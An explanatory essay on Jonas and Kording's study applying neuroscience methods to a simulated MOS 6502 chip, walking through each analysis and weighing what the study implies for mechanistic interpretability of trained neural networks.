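# "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" and its lessons for interpretability

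## The question, the chip and what would count as understanding it

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* is a paper by Eric Jonas, then a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Konrad Kording, then a neuroscientist at Northwestern University. They applied the methods neuroscientists use on brains to a simulation of a 1970s computer chip that engineers understand completely. The methods found plenty of structure but didn't explain how the chip computes. Jonas and Kording posted a preprint on May 26, 2016, and *PLoS Computational Biology* published the final version on January 12, 2017. People who study how artificial neural networks work have since begun reading the paper too, and some of them take it as a warning about their own methods.

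### The radio

Jonas and Kording were arguing against the belief, which they thought was popular in neuroscience, that the field mainly lacks data. On this view, once experimenters can record from enough neurons and map enough connections, good algorithms will turn the recordings into insight. Large programmes already under way were based roughly on this view. On a project page, *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, Jonas mentions the Obama administration's BRAIN Initiative and projects at the defence research agency DARPA, which aimed to record from a million neurons at once. Jonas also points out that researchers cannot tell whether an analysis algorithm is useful without the data, or whether the data will be useful without a way to test the algorithms.

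The solution is to test the method on a system with ground truth, meaning a correct account of how the system works that people know independently of the method. The model for this was the biologist Yuri Lazebnik's essay *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, published in *Cancer Cell* in 2002. Lazebnik worked on apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves. Researchers in that field were publishing about 10,000 papers a year but seemed to understand apoptosis less as the papers accumulated. A high school mathematics teacher had once advised Lazebnik to test an approach on a problem with a known solution, and Lazebnik chose a broken transistor radio with about a hundred components.

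To study a radio, biologists would get a grant for a large supply of identical working ones, open them, and sort the parts by shape and colour. Then they would remove parts one at a time, or shoot the radios with metal particles, and see which radios malfunctioned. A lucky postdoc would find that removing a certain wire stops the music, and the long extendable object at the end of that wire would be named the Most Important Component. A graduate student elsewhere would find that some radios need a graphite object instead, and name it the Really Important Component. Both objects are antennas, and the two camps would argue until somebody discovered the switch between them.

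Lazebnik then asks whether this knowledge would help the biologists repair the radio. It would if one part were visibly burnt. But if several adjustable parts are out of tune, their appearance and connections don't reveal the fault, so the biologists can't fix a radio that an ordinary repairman could. Lazebnik attributes the difference to language, since engineers use standard, quantitative circuit diagrams while biologists draw a favourite protein with arrows pointing in all directions.

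Lazebnik also answered colleagues who thought cells too complex for the comparison, arguing that an approach that does badly on a simple system is unlikely to do better on a complicated one. Jonas and Kording make the same inference when they ask how methods that fail on a simple processor could be expected to work on a brain. Much of their argument depends on this inference, which holds only if the simple system is hard in the same ways as the complicated one, or in fewer of them.

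The story about shooting radios was a thought experiment, and so were the versions about brains. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (2014), Joshua Brown imagined specialists studying a desktop computer. One of them lowers an electrode into the part of the processor that does arithmetic, finds a spot that responds to certain numbers, and concludes that it must be a "number representation area". Jonas and Kording cite Brown's tale among others and describe their own work as a concrete implementation of the idea. For that they needed a system that was more complicated than a radio but that people still understood at every level.

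### The chip

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" examines the MOS 6502, a processor launched in 1975. The chip ran the Apple I, and a nearly identical version, the 6507, ran the Atari Video Computer System. The 6502's designers laid it out by hand on drafting boards, so there was no digital design file. People had to recover the wiring from the chip itself, much as anatomists do with brains.

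A group called Visual6502 had already mapped the chip's transistors and wiring. *Visualizing a Classic CPU in Action* (James, Silverman and Silverman, 2010) describes how they photographed the chip's surface through a microscope, stripped the chip down to its lowest layer, photographed it again, and traced the outline of every region in every layer. They then used simple geometric rules about which outlines overlap to derive the netlist, the complete list of the chip's transistors and the connections between them. They made 8 errors in tracing more than 20,000 components, and caught each one as they went. The netlist is the chip's equivalent of a connectome, the complete wiring map of a nervous system.

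The netlist has 3,510 ordinary transistors, which work as switches, and 1,018 "pull-up" transistors, which hold a wire at high voltage unless something drains it. The photographs did not capture the layer that marks the pull-ups, so the team inferred them from the surrounding wiring.

A simulator can run a netlist of this quality, tracking the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor and producing about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. No one has ever made such a complete recording from an animal. If lack of data were the main obstacle to understanding, the chip should be easy to understand.

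Jonas and Kording used three video games as "behaviours": Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They simulated ten seconds of each, which gave more than 250 frames of picture per game. Nobody played the games, because the simulator managed only about 1,000 clock cycles per second, where the real chip runs at a million or more, and nobody had reconstructed the hardware for the controls. A "behaviour" here therefore means the machine starting up a game and drawing the screen without input. This covers only a small part of what the chip can do, and it mixes many kinds of computation. Jonas and Kording could have written small programs that exercise one operation at a time, but they chose not to because neuroscientists have no way to do that to an animal. That is a fair comparison, but it made the task harder than it had to be.

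In other respects the chip is an easier test case than a brain. It has one type of switching transistor, with three terminals, while a human brain has hundreds of types of neuron. It is also deterministic, and an experimenter can change anything in it and run it again. Jonas and Kording concede that brains are noisier, more redundant and far more specialised, and they say the processor is closer to the roundworm *C. elegans* than to a mouse.

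### Three standards of understanding

The most useful thing about the chip may be that we can say what an analysis of it is missing, which is harder than complaining that the analysis yields no real understanding.

Jonas and Kording consider three standards. The first, from Lazebnik, is that you understand a system when you can fix it. Applied to a single part, this means describing its inputs, its outputs and the transformation between them so exactly that a synthetic part could replace it, which some engineers are attempting with memory prostheses. The preprint adds that on this view the ability to fix something is enough. Lazebnik's example of a burnt component suggests that it isn't, since anyone can replace a burnt part without knowing what it does. The replacement test is stricter, but a substitute could match a part's inputs and outputs and still work differently inside.

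The second standard comes from the vision scientist David Marr, whose book *Vision* (1982) distinguishes three levels of analysis. Marr's example is a supermarket cash register. The top level covers what the machine computes and why. The register adds because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods does not change the total, paying for two piles separately costs the same as paying for them together, and returning an item cancels its price. Together, those rules define addition. The middle level covers the representation and the algorithm, such as decimal numerals added from the right with a carry whenever a column exceeds 9. The bottom level covers the physical device that carries out the algorithm. A child adding with a pencil may use the same algorithm as the register's transistors.

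Marr held that the levels are only loosely connected, with a wide choice at each, so facts about one do not determine the others. He urged "extreme caution" in inferring algorithms from neural recordings before having a clear idea of what needs to be computed. The methods Jonas and Kording tried on the chip start from that kind of low-level data.

The scheme was never as fixed as it looks in textbooks. The original memo, Marr and Poggio's *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, had four levels and separated the mechanism from the hardware that implements it. Much later, Poggio (2012), in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, proposed adding learning and evolution at the top, because a description of how a system learns might be deeper than a description of what it has learned. The learning level applies to a trained neural network but not to a hand-drawn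 chip.

Jonas and Kording apply the third standard by asking how small circuit elements give rise to computation. For a processor, undergraduate courses teach the answer. Tracing one instruction down to those elements shows the kind of account the paper's methods were supposed to lead towards.

Suppose a program tells the processor to add two numbers. The processor fetches the instruction from memory. A decoder turns it into electrical signals that switch other parts of the chip on and off. In this case they enable the arithmetic logic unit, which adds the contents of two registers, small stores that hold one byte each. The next instruction may send the sum back to memory. (The example is schematic. The real 6502 adds a byte to one particular register, the accumulator.)

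The arithmetic unit contains an adder for whole bytes, which is made up of a row of one-bit adders, one for each binary digit. Each one-bit adder takes one digit from each number, plus a carry from its neighbour on the right. It outputs 1 if an odd number of its three inputs are 1, and passes on a carry if at least two of them are. To add 5 and 3, or 0101 and 0011 in binary, the rightmost adder gets 1 and 1, so it outputs 0 and carries 1. The next two adders each get a 1, a 0 and the carry, so they also output 0 and carry 1. The fourth gets two 0s and the carry, so it outputs 1. The result is 1000, which is 8.

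Each one-bit adder consists of a few logic gates, and each gate is defined by a small table of inputs and outputs. A NAND gate, for example, outputs 0 when both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. On this type of chip, it takes three transistors. One is a pull-up that holds the output wire high, and the other two are switches connected in series between that wire and ground. Both switches conduct only when both inputs are high, and the wire then goes low.

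That explanation is complete, and hardly any of it concerns particular transistors. It uses terms like "register", "decoder" and "adder", each of which covers many transistors. A transistor in that gate also does the same job whether the sum is a score in Space Invaders or a position in Pitfall. An experimenter who knows only which transistors were busy during which game would still be far from discovering that they form an adder.

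### Why people who study neural networks read it

An artificial neural network is a program that consists mostly of numbers. Its simple units are arranged in layers, and each unit combines weighted signals from other units and passes on a result. The results for a given input are the network's activations. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the weights by adjusting them little by little until the outputs are good. This produces a working system with no design document.

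Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to write that document afterwards, by reverse-engineering the network's internal computations. It rests on the belief that networks, in the words of *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), "admit a human-understandable, mechanistic description". Part of the motive is safety. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda asks how anyone could tell whether a system is being genuinely helpful or just telling people what they want to hear. Judging its outputs alone may not be enough to tell the difference.

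In interpretability, a *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a curve in an image. The activations of a layer with *n* units can be treated as a point in *n*-dimensional space. Researchers often look for a feature as a direction in that space, and the feature is stronger the further the point lies along that direction. A *circuit* is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. Both ideas owe much to a 2020 paper from Chris Olah's team at OpenAI, which looked for the images that most activate single units. *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* compares this to studying a neuron's tuning curve, a plot of how strongly the neuron responds as an external quantity varies.

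*Ablation* means disabling part of a network to see what changes. In a brain or the 6502, this is called a lesion. A *probe* is a simple model that researchers train to predict some property from the activations, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. A *sparse autoencoder* expresses the activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. This set usually has more features than the layer has units, because networks seem to store more features than they have units by representing them as overlapping directions in the space of activations.

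Neuroscientists would recognise much of this list. *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, an essay by a neuroscientist, calls the field "LLM neuroscience, no more, no less" (an LLM is a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots), but rejects the chip as a model for either brains or networks. An essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interpretability papers, compares interpretability to reverse-engineering a computer program. If that is the goal, a processor running a program is an obvious thing to practise on. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), which belongs to the field's more philosophical literature, also cites the microprocessor study.

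The worry is that an interpretability result can look like an explanation without being one. The argument for this has three premises: standard neuroscience methods failed to explain a chip, even with perfect data; a trained network is at least as hard to explain as the chip, in the ways that matter; and interpretability methods are closely related to the ones that failed. The argument is only as strong as its weakest premise, and someone can accept the first without accepting the other two.

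Jonas and Kording did not make this argument. They briefly discuss artificial neural networks as another engineered system that scientists were trying to reverse-engineer. They mention methods that get a network to paint images or that find the best stimulus for each of its areas, and they grant some progress on networks that classify pictures. More complex systems, they write, are "still completely opaque". They wrote this before the first large language models. They infer that if people find deep learning this hard to understand, then a brain that learns by anything like gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains a network, may be hard to understand too.

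## What each neuroscience method found in the chip

Jonas and Kording ran seven analyses, starting with the chip's wiring and ending with recordings of every transistor at once. Most of the results describe the data accurately, but they are an unreliable basis for claims about how the chip works.

### Types of transistor

The wiring analysis used a program that Jonas and Kording had introduced earlier, in *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2015), to sort cells into types from a connectome. The program assumes that each cell belongs to one hidden type, and that the chance of a connection between two cells depends on their types and the distance between them. It searches for the sorting that makes the observed wiring most probable, and estimates the number of types as part of that search. On 950 cells from a mouse retina, its groups roughly matched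 the broad classes that anatomists use, but were coarser than the anatomists' full list of 71 types.

They also ran the program on the part of the 6502 that contains three registers, X, Y and S. It sorted the transistors into a few groups, laid out in rows and columns across the chip. One group contained "clocked" transistors, which hold a stored digit. Two others contained transistors with one terminal wired to ground, most of which work as inverters, turning a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. Another group contained transistors that control whether the three registers take data from a shared set of wires or put data onto it.

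In 2015 Jonas and Kording presented this result as a success, since a computer architect would recognise the types. Two years later they reprinted it and called it "superficially impressive", because the chip has only one physical type of transistor. Both readings seem right. The groups are real, since an inverter does a different job from a transistor that stores a digit. But unlike cell types in the retina, they are groups of positions in a circuit, not different kinds of component.

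Jonas and Kording also went outside the analysis to name the groups, using the original schematics to work out that one group stored digits and another inverted signals. Without schematics, which neuroscientists don't have for the brain, they would have had coloured clusters and no way to tell what they were for.

A wiring map is still useful, since the simulator runs on one. But the map doesn't explain how the chip works, and Jonas and Kording say that no existing algorithm can infer function from anatomy much beyond sorting cells into types.

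### Breaking one transistor at a time

For the lesion study, they forced each transistor's input high in turn, so that the transistor stayed on, and started each game. They counted a game as working if the machine drew the first frame.

| Effect of the lesion | Transistors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stops all three games | 1,560 | 44% |
| Stops two games | 200 | 6% |
| Stops one game | 186 | 5% |
| Stops no game | 1,565 | 45% |

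(The counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip's 3,510 switching transistors, so one of them must be slightly off.)

Lesioning any one of 186 transistors stops only one game. In both versions of the paper, Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to interpret these as Donkey Kong transistors or Space Invaders transistors, because they carry out simple functions, such as addition, that any program might use. In the preprint, they wrote that one might conclude that such transistors are "uniquely responsible" for a game. The published article has "uniquely necessary", which is closer to what a lesion can show.

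An invented example shows how a Donkey Kong transistor could arise. Suppose a lesion makes one transistor permanently ground the wire that takes the carry from an adder's ones column to its twos column, so the carry is always 0. The adder still gets 2 + 1 right, because 10 + 01 in binary needs no carry and gives 11, or 3. But for 3 + 1, which is 11 + 01, the ones column gives 0 and should carry 1. The carry is lost, so the adder gives 10, or 2.

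Suppose two games each start a counter at 2 and repeatedly add 1 before drawing anything. Space Invaders waits for the counter to reach 3, and Donkey Kong waits for 4. With the transistor disabled, the counter goes from 2 to 3 and back to 2 forever, so Space Invaders starts but Donkey Kong never draws its first frame. A lesion study would list the transistor as necessary for Donkey Kong alone. But the transistor isn't specific to either game. If somebody edited Space Invaders to wait for 4 too, the transistor would become necessary for both games without any change to the chip.

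The lesion shows that Donkey Kong won't start without this part, but it is a mistake to infer the part's causal role (the operation it performs) from that failure. Jonas told Science News (*What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, 2016) that the gulf between knowing that a broken transistor stops a game and understanding how the transistor helps compute is "incredibly vast".

The categories in the table also depend on the choice of games and the test for damage, which have little to do with the chip. The simulator came with a fourth game, Asteroids, which Jonas and Kording dropped because it didn't reliably drive the graphics hardware. If it had worked, some of the 186 would probably have stopped two games. The test counts a lesion that ruins the second frame as harmless, so the 1,565 transistors in the last row aren't necessarily idle.

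How a transistor is broken also matters. The NAND gate described earlier has two switches in series between its output and ground. If one switch is stuck on, the output depends only on the other, and the gate becomes an inverter. If that switch is missing, the output can never connect to ground, so the gate outputs 1 whatever its inputs. Removing transistors could therefore have produced a different list from jamming them on.

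Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, followed up the chip result by testing whether breaking parts in combination works better than breaking them one at a time. They used a small network they had evolved to play Space Invaders. When they removed one neuron and all 11 of its connections, the network played about as well as before. When they cut only that neuron's connection to itself, the score fell more than after any other single lesion. Apparently, leaving the neuron in place without its feedback did more harm than removing it.

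Fakhar and Hilgetag then lesioned many combinations of parts and gave each part a Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages how much the score changes when a part joins each possible group of the others. They estimated these values from 1,000 random orderings because the number of groups doubles with every added part. The neuron that had looked unimportant now ranked first. This method is better at identifying which parts matter, but it still ranks them by their contribution to a score, and they had to examine the network's mechanism separately to find out what the neuron did. On the chip, the invented carry transistor would presumably still matter for one game and not for the other.

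### Tuning, correlation and rhythm

The next three analyses used recordings of the chip without altering it. Jonas and Kording treated each time a transistor switched on as a "spike", like a neuron's electrical pulse, and the resulting patterns looked surprisingly like recordings from neurons.

Jonas and Kording first plotted tuning curves. For every pixel that Space Invaders drew, they counted each transistor's spikes over the previous 100 timesteps and plotted the average count against the pixel's brightness. A few transistors were strongly tuned. Some had a single preferred brightness, and others had more complicated curves. A neuroscientist who found cells like these in a visual area of the brain might well call them brightness detectors.

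The article shows five transistors that appear tuned to the brightness of a pixel, though none is directly related to it. Jonas and Kording think the tuning probably reflects differences between stages of the game. If the program runs one routine while it draws a bright part of the screen and another while it draws a dark part, every transistor that is more active in the first routine will seem tuned to bright pixels, even if it counts lines. A tuning curve also can't distinguish a part that calculates something from a part that supplies its inputs or uses its result.

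For the second analysis, they picked 64 transistors at random from those with close to average activity and looked at the first 100 milliseconds of Space Invaders. For each moment they wrote a "spike word", a string of 64 digits with a 1 for every transistor that had just switched on. A model that treated the 64 transistors as independent was badly wrong about how many would switch on together, even though most pairs were barely correlated.

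This is consistent because weak correlations add up. If *N* units have equal variance and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their total is 1 + (*N* − 1)ρ times what it would be if they were independent. With 64 units and an invented correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1 + 63 × 0.05 = 4.15.

Neuroscientists had found the same combination of weak pairwise and strong overall correlation in groups of neurons, and often took it as a clue to how neurons interact. The chip's transistors produce very similar statistics, though they interact in a simple way. They also share a clock, which would by itself make some of them switch together. The pattern can therefore arise from very different mechanisms, so finding it in a brain rules out fewer explanations than one might hope.

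The third analysis imitated recordings that pick up many neurons at once, such as local field potentials, the averaged electrical activity of a patch of tissue. Jonas and Kording added up the switching within each of several regions of the chip while it ran Donkey Kong, giving less weight to transistors further from the region's centre, and smoothed the totals over time. The signals looked much like brain signals. Different regions had different rhythms, and the power at each frequency roughly followed a power law, falling in proportion to a fixed power of the frequency.

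Some neuroscientists read a power law as strong evidence of self-organised criticality, a state in which a system keeps itself at the edge between order and disorder. That seems unlikely to describe the 6502. Others take a rich mixture of frequencies as a sign of varied underlying biophysics, but the chip produces such a mixture with a single kind of switch. Jonas and Kording say they had expected much sharper peaks.

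"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" concludes that the particular frequencies in the chip's activity, and their locations, are by-products of the computation. That is probably right for most of them, but the computation would stop if an engineer stopped one of the chip's rhythms, its clock. You can't tell from a peak in a spectrum whether it comes from a clock or from a routine that happens to repeat.

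### Predicting one region from another

Jonas and Kording used the same regional signals to ask which parts of the chip influence which. Their method was Granger causality, which despite its name is a test of prediction. To test whether region X influences region Y, an analyst fits two models of Y. The first uses only Y's own past:

Y(t) = a₁Y(t−1) + … + aₚY(t−p) + error

The second adds the past of X:

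Y(t) = a₁Y(t−1) + … + aₚY(t−p) + b₁X(t−1) + … + bₚX(t−p) + error

X is said to "Granger-cause" Y if a model that uses the past of both X and Y predicts Y better than a model that uses only Y's past. Jonas and Kording used the conditional version, in which both models also include the other recorded regions, so X is credited only with what those regions don't already predict. They looked back 20 timesteps (p = 20) and used 100 one-millisecond stretches from each game.

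The recordings came from five regions with known functions: two parts of the instruction decoder, the status bits (which record facts about recent results, such as whether the last one was zero), some of the registers, and part of the accumulator. The analysis correctly indicated that the decoders affect the status bits and that the registers affect the accumulator. It also showed the decoder influencing the registers, which fits the textbook account.

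Two results were wrong. In Donkey Kong, the two parts of the decoder seemed to communicate, although they work independently. In Pitfall, the accumulator seemed to have no effect on the registers, although the chip can pass data from the accumulator to the registers.

The false link may come from a shared cause. Both parts of the decoder respond to the same instruction, and if one responds slightly earlier, its activity will help predict the other's. Including other regions in the model removes this problem only if one of them carries the shared signal.

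The missing link, from the accumulator to the registers, is more debatable. Pitfall's start-up code may rarely have moved anything along it, in which case the analysis was right about those few milliseconds and wrong only as a description of the chip. Someone who didn't already know the chip couldn't tell whether the analysis had missed the link or the link had rarely been used, nor could they tell the true links from the false one. Even a perfect diagram of influences between regions would leave out what the signals do when they arrive.

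### Six components

The last analysis used all 3,510 transistors together. Dimensionality reduction summarises the activity of many units by a few underlying signals, and neuroscientists increasingly rely on it as their recordings grow. Jonas and Kording chose non-negative matrix factorisation. Put the activity into a table X, with a row for each transistor and a column for each moment. The method looks for two smaller tables, W and H, with no negative entries, that minimise

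||WH − X||²

The reconstruction error is the sum of the squared differences between the product WH and the real data. With six components, H has six rows, each a signal that rises and falls over time. W has six columns, which give the strength of each signal in each transistor. Over the 100,000 timesteps that Jonas and Kording analysed, the factorization replaces 351 million numbers with about 620,000.

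To interpret the components, Jonas and Kording compared each one with 25 signals inside the processor whose purpose they knew. One component closely followed the processor's clock and another followed the clock's opposite phase, which matches the 6502's actual two-phase clock. A third followed the signal that switches the chip between reading from memory and writing to it.

These signals are real, and this is probably the most successful of the seven analyses, but it relied heavily on human choices and prior knowledge. Jonas and Kording chose six components by hand because that number gave the most interpretable results. Six components and 25 signals make 150 possible matches, and they show the ones that were particularly easy to interpret. Most importantly, someone had to know the 25 signals beforehand.

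Neuroscientists also often find components that track a variable of interest, and usually conclude that the variable matters to the brain. A processor does depend on its clock and its read-write signal, but knowing this explains very little about how it processes information. In the preprint, Jonas and Kording add that these signals are so global that much cruder recordings could probably have revealed them.

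It isn't surprising that global signals came out first, because the method minimises an error summed over every transistor, and a signal that thousands of transistors share reduces that error far more than one confined to a small adder. The method is also linear, so it can only represent activity as a weighted sum of components. A weighted sum can't represent even a NAND gate. The gate outputs 1 when both inputs are 0 and still outputs 1 when only one input is 1, so the sum would have to give each input a weight of zero. The sum would then also be 1 when both inputs are 1, but a NAND gate outputs 0 in that case.

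### What would have helped

In the published article, Jonas and Kording acknowledge that they made "naïve use" of these methods, a phrase that isn't in the preprint. They also list as a limitation that they "just simulated booting", with no player input, though a player would have supplied input only through a few switches and a joystick. Converting the transistors' on-off states into spikes may have introduced artefacts. They used classic methods that graduate students learn, and newer ones might do better.

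Some neuroscientists raised roughly this objection from the start. According to Science News, when Jonas presented the work at an MIT workshop in 2015, some of the audience said it was a great idea and others said it attacked a straw man.

Jonas and Kording suggest several remedies but tried none of them on the chip. One is to develop methods that look explicitly for hierarchy. An engineer explains the chip as transistors within gates within adders within an arithmetic unit, and a flat list of six components can't show that nesting. Another is to combine data from several processors, since a finding about one chip should apply to others, just as a finding about one mouse should apply to other mice.

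"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" says that better theory would have been the most obvious help, because anyone who knew that the chip had adders could have searched for them. Although the point was to discover the adders, this isn't as circular as it sounds, because a researcher could guess that a machine does arithmetic in binary without having seen its schematics, and then test the guess.

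They also wanted experiments that isolate one computation, and they write that lesions would mean much more if the experimenter could control exactly which code the processor was running. In the invented adder, the carry from the ones column could still be stuck at 0 while the chip does nothing except add numbers that the experimenter chooses. It would get 2 + 1 and 2 + 2 right, but it would give 0 for 1 + 1 and 2 for 3 + 1. After more sums, the experimenter could see that the answer is wrong only when both numbers are odd, and that it is then always 2 too small. Anyone who knows binary could work out that the lesion has removed the carry from the ones column, although the same lesion earlier seemed to reveal a Donkey Kong transistor.

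## Whether a chip is a fair stand-in for a trained network

The pessimistic argument about interpretability rests on three claims: standard neuroscience methods failed on the chip, interpretability researchers use methods of the same kind, and a trained network is no easier to explain than the chip in the respects that made those methods fail. If all three are true, we should expect interpretability research to find plenty of structure in trained networks but give us little understanding of how they work.

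The claim about shared methods has some support. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that neither a successful probe nor a damaging ablation establishes what operation a part performs. The other two claims depend on each other, because we can't tell whether networks share the chip's difficulties without knowing why the methods failed on the chip. If chips are bad subjects for these methods, their failure on the chip is weak evidence about networks.

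### Whether the test was fair

Three games starting up without a player are a poor sample of what a processor can do. Jonas and Kording reply that brain research has the same limits. Much research on movement uses simple reaching tasks, which they compare to a game with a joystick. Even the simplest laboratory behaviours involve attention and several senses, so they don't isolate one computation either.

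That is a good defence of a paper about neuroscience, but it doesn't help an argument about neural networks. Jonas and Kording kept to the limits of animal research, but interpretability researchers can give a network any input they like, including thousands of sentences that differ by a single word. So the chip study shows that the methods fail under restrictions that apply to animals but not to networks.

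In February 2017, a month after the chip study appeared, Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues argued in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* that more data and better algorithms wouldn't have helped. They don't count ten seconds of a game without a player as behaviour, but they think even a complete recording of a person playing a whole game would reveal nothing meaningful about how the processor is organised. The recording would contain endless patterns, and researchers couldn't choose between them without a hypothesis about what the machine has to do. An engineer who wanted to copy the machine would first study how the characters move on screen, how the score changes and what the joystick does, and only then ask how the chip makes this happen.

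Their best example of this approach is the research on how barn owls locate sounds in the dark. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right. In 1948 the psychologist Lloyd Jeffress proposed that the signals from the two ears travel along paths with different delays to a set of neurons that fire only when both signals arrive together. If the sound reaches the left ear 100 microseconds early, the signals meet at the neuron whose left-hand path takes 100 microseconds longer, so which neuron fires indicates the direction. Experimenters later found these delays and detectors in barn owls. Krakauer and colleagues find it hard to imagine that anyone would have recognised them from recordings alone. But gerbils solve the same problem with a different algorithm, so an analysis of the task doesn't settle how a given animal does it.

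For the 6502, this advice fits the game better than the chip. Somebody who watches Donkey Kong closely can work out that the machine must store the positions of the barrels and check whether one has hit the player, but that describes the program. Krakauer and colleagues wanted the methods to discover the processor's cycle of fetching, decoding and executing instructions, which is the same in every game and never shows on the screen.

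Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, draw a similar lesson for language models. They blame the chip study's failure on strategies that didn't exploit the regular ways in which people can manipulate such a system. Language models accept ordinary language, so Holtzman and Tan want researchers to experiment with prompts, the text that people give to a model. They mention experiments in which a model could decode a simple cipher but had trouble encoding messages in it. Someone who looked only at activations might never think to look for that asymmetry. But prompting doesn't show what causes it, so interpretability researchers would still need to explain it.

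A different objection is that people do reverse-engineer chips and programs, and often succeed. Chris Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), takes this as the model for the whole field. A network has far too many possible inputs for anyone to understand it by checking its response to each. The same is true of programs, so engineers read the code, which is much shorter than a list of the program's responses to every input. For example, there are 65,536 ways to pair two one-byte numbers, but a description of a one-bit adder, repeated eight times, covers all the sums.

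Jonas and Kording conclude that neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor, but would not with their current approaches. The netlist contains every gate, and an engineer can trace the adder in it. Their analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors into types rather than grouping them into gates, because the method included no definition of a gate.

Whether the engineers' success carries over to networks is less certain. A reverse engineer must work out which pieces of memory belong together as one variable, and what each variable means. Olah thinks the equivalent task for networks, breaking activations into pieces that people can understand separately, is arguably the central one. This is difficult because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. He expects the work to be at least as hard as reverse-engineering a large, complicated program.

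The methods did fail on the chip, but people used them without a theory of the machine or control over what it was computing. Interpretability researchers have that control, but less of the theory.

### Complete access

Olah's earlier essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists six advantages that people who study artificial networks have over neuroscientists. These advantages become a less convincing answer to the pessimist when we compare them with what Jonas and Kording had.

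| Advantage over neuroscience | Available for the simulated 6502? |
|---|---|
| Recording every neuron's response to any number of inputs | Yes, for every transistor, though the study used only three games |
| Knowing every connection and its strength | Yes, from the netlist and the known behaviour of a transistor |
| Many neurons are copies with the same weights | Partly, since the chip repeats circuits such as the one-bit adder |
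| Building an input that strongly activates a chosen neuron | Not tried |
| Removing, forcing or editing any part | Yes |
| Different researchers can study the same network | Yes, anyone can run the same simulation |

The copies matter most in networks that process images, which apply the same detector at every position in the picture. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* puts the first visual area of the human brain at about 150 million neurons, while the early layers of one well-studied image network have about 1,000 different neurons, few enough for a person to look at them all.

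Researchers can construct an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron in a trained network, but the chip study had no equivalent method. They start with random noise and adjust it step by step to make the neuron more active, so whatever appears in the final image is there because it raised the neuron's activity. If a whole dog's head appears, the neuron probably detects dogs' heads, but if only an ear appears, it probably detects ears. These possibilities are harder to tell apart using ordinary photographs, because dogs' heads usually appear with ears. Applying this method to a transistor would be harder, even with custom code. A slightly different image usually has a slightly different effect on a neuron, but a program with one altered digit may do something else entirely, so researchers couldn't rely on small changes to increase the transistor's activity step by step.

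Full access can't make a network easier to explain than the chip, because the chip study had full access too. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015), published before the chip study, pointed out that researchers can know a trained network's connections, the activity of every neuron, the learning rule and all the training data, and still have to decide what it would mean to understand the network.

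Olah returned to the comparison with brains in a keynote at Cosyne 2026, a computational neuroscience conference. Olah asked the organisers not to post the talk online, but an attendee described it in *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026). According to the attendee, Olah argued that language models are easier to study than brains, and that if people can't figure out the models, they probably can't figure out the brain either. This is the same inference Lazebnik drew from the radio, with the network as the easy case. It is compatible with the chip study, because a network could be easier to study than a brain and still be too hard to figure out.

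The attendee, not Olah, added that a biologist can't understand a radio and a neuroscientist can't understand a microprocessor, and answered "Maybe?" to whether a neuroscientist can understand a chatbot. The claim about the microprocessor is stronger than Jonas and Kording's own conclusion.

### Designed layers and trained parts

A better objection comes from the essay *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*. Transistor designers and video game programmers gave little thought to each other's work. Engineers deliberately separate the layers of a computer so that they can change one without disturbing the others, which the essay calls "abstraction segregation". There is therefore little reason to expect a transistor's activity to correspond to anything that happens in a game.

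Training doesn't keep layers apart in this way, because it adjusts all the weights together. Nobody can redesign one part from scratch and put it back behind the same interface, a point the essay summarises as "Learning does not refactor." The parts therefore end up closely related to the network's task. The author thinks this is why neuroscience-style methods find units that correspond to recognisable things in brains and networks, but not in processors.

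The dates of the games support this. The 6502 went on sale in 1975, while Space Invaders came out in 1978, Donkey Kong in 1981 and Pitfall in 1982, so no transistor was put there for any of these games. In a network that learned to play one game, by contrast, training set every weight to suit that game. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* mentions an experiment in which researchers removed features from a game-playing network and made it blind to one particular enemy while its other abilities survived. The lesions on the chip only appeared to give this kind of result.

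Tuning curves can still be informative on a general-purpose machine if the experimenter records from its memory instead of its processor. A byte might hold the score in Space Invaders and the player's position in Pitfall, and tuning curves would correctly identify what it holds in each game. The transistors in the adder would be as puzzling as before, because they work on scores and positions alike. The same method can therefore succeed or fail on the same machine, depending on whether the experimenter looks at the program's data or at the hardware that processes any data.

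Olah compares a network's parameters (mostly its weights) to a computer program, its activations to the computer's memory, and its architecture to the processor. In this comparison, the 6502 corresponds to the architecture, the one part of a network that nobody has to reverse-engineer, because people wrote it. The chip's biggest weakness as a stand-in is probably that Jonas and Kording were trying to discover a processor from its activity while it ran programs, whereas interpretability researchers already know the processor and want to discover the program.

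The chip is still relevant, though. People use one language model to translate, write code and answer medical questions, so the prompt acts a little like a program. A network with such varied uses benefits from parts that perform the same operation on any content, as an adder does. *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?* describes one such operation. If word A came before word B earlier in a text, the network predicts B the next time A appears, even if those words were never in its training data.

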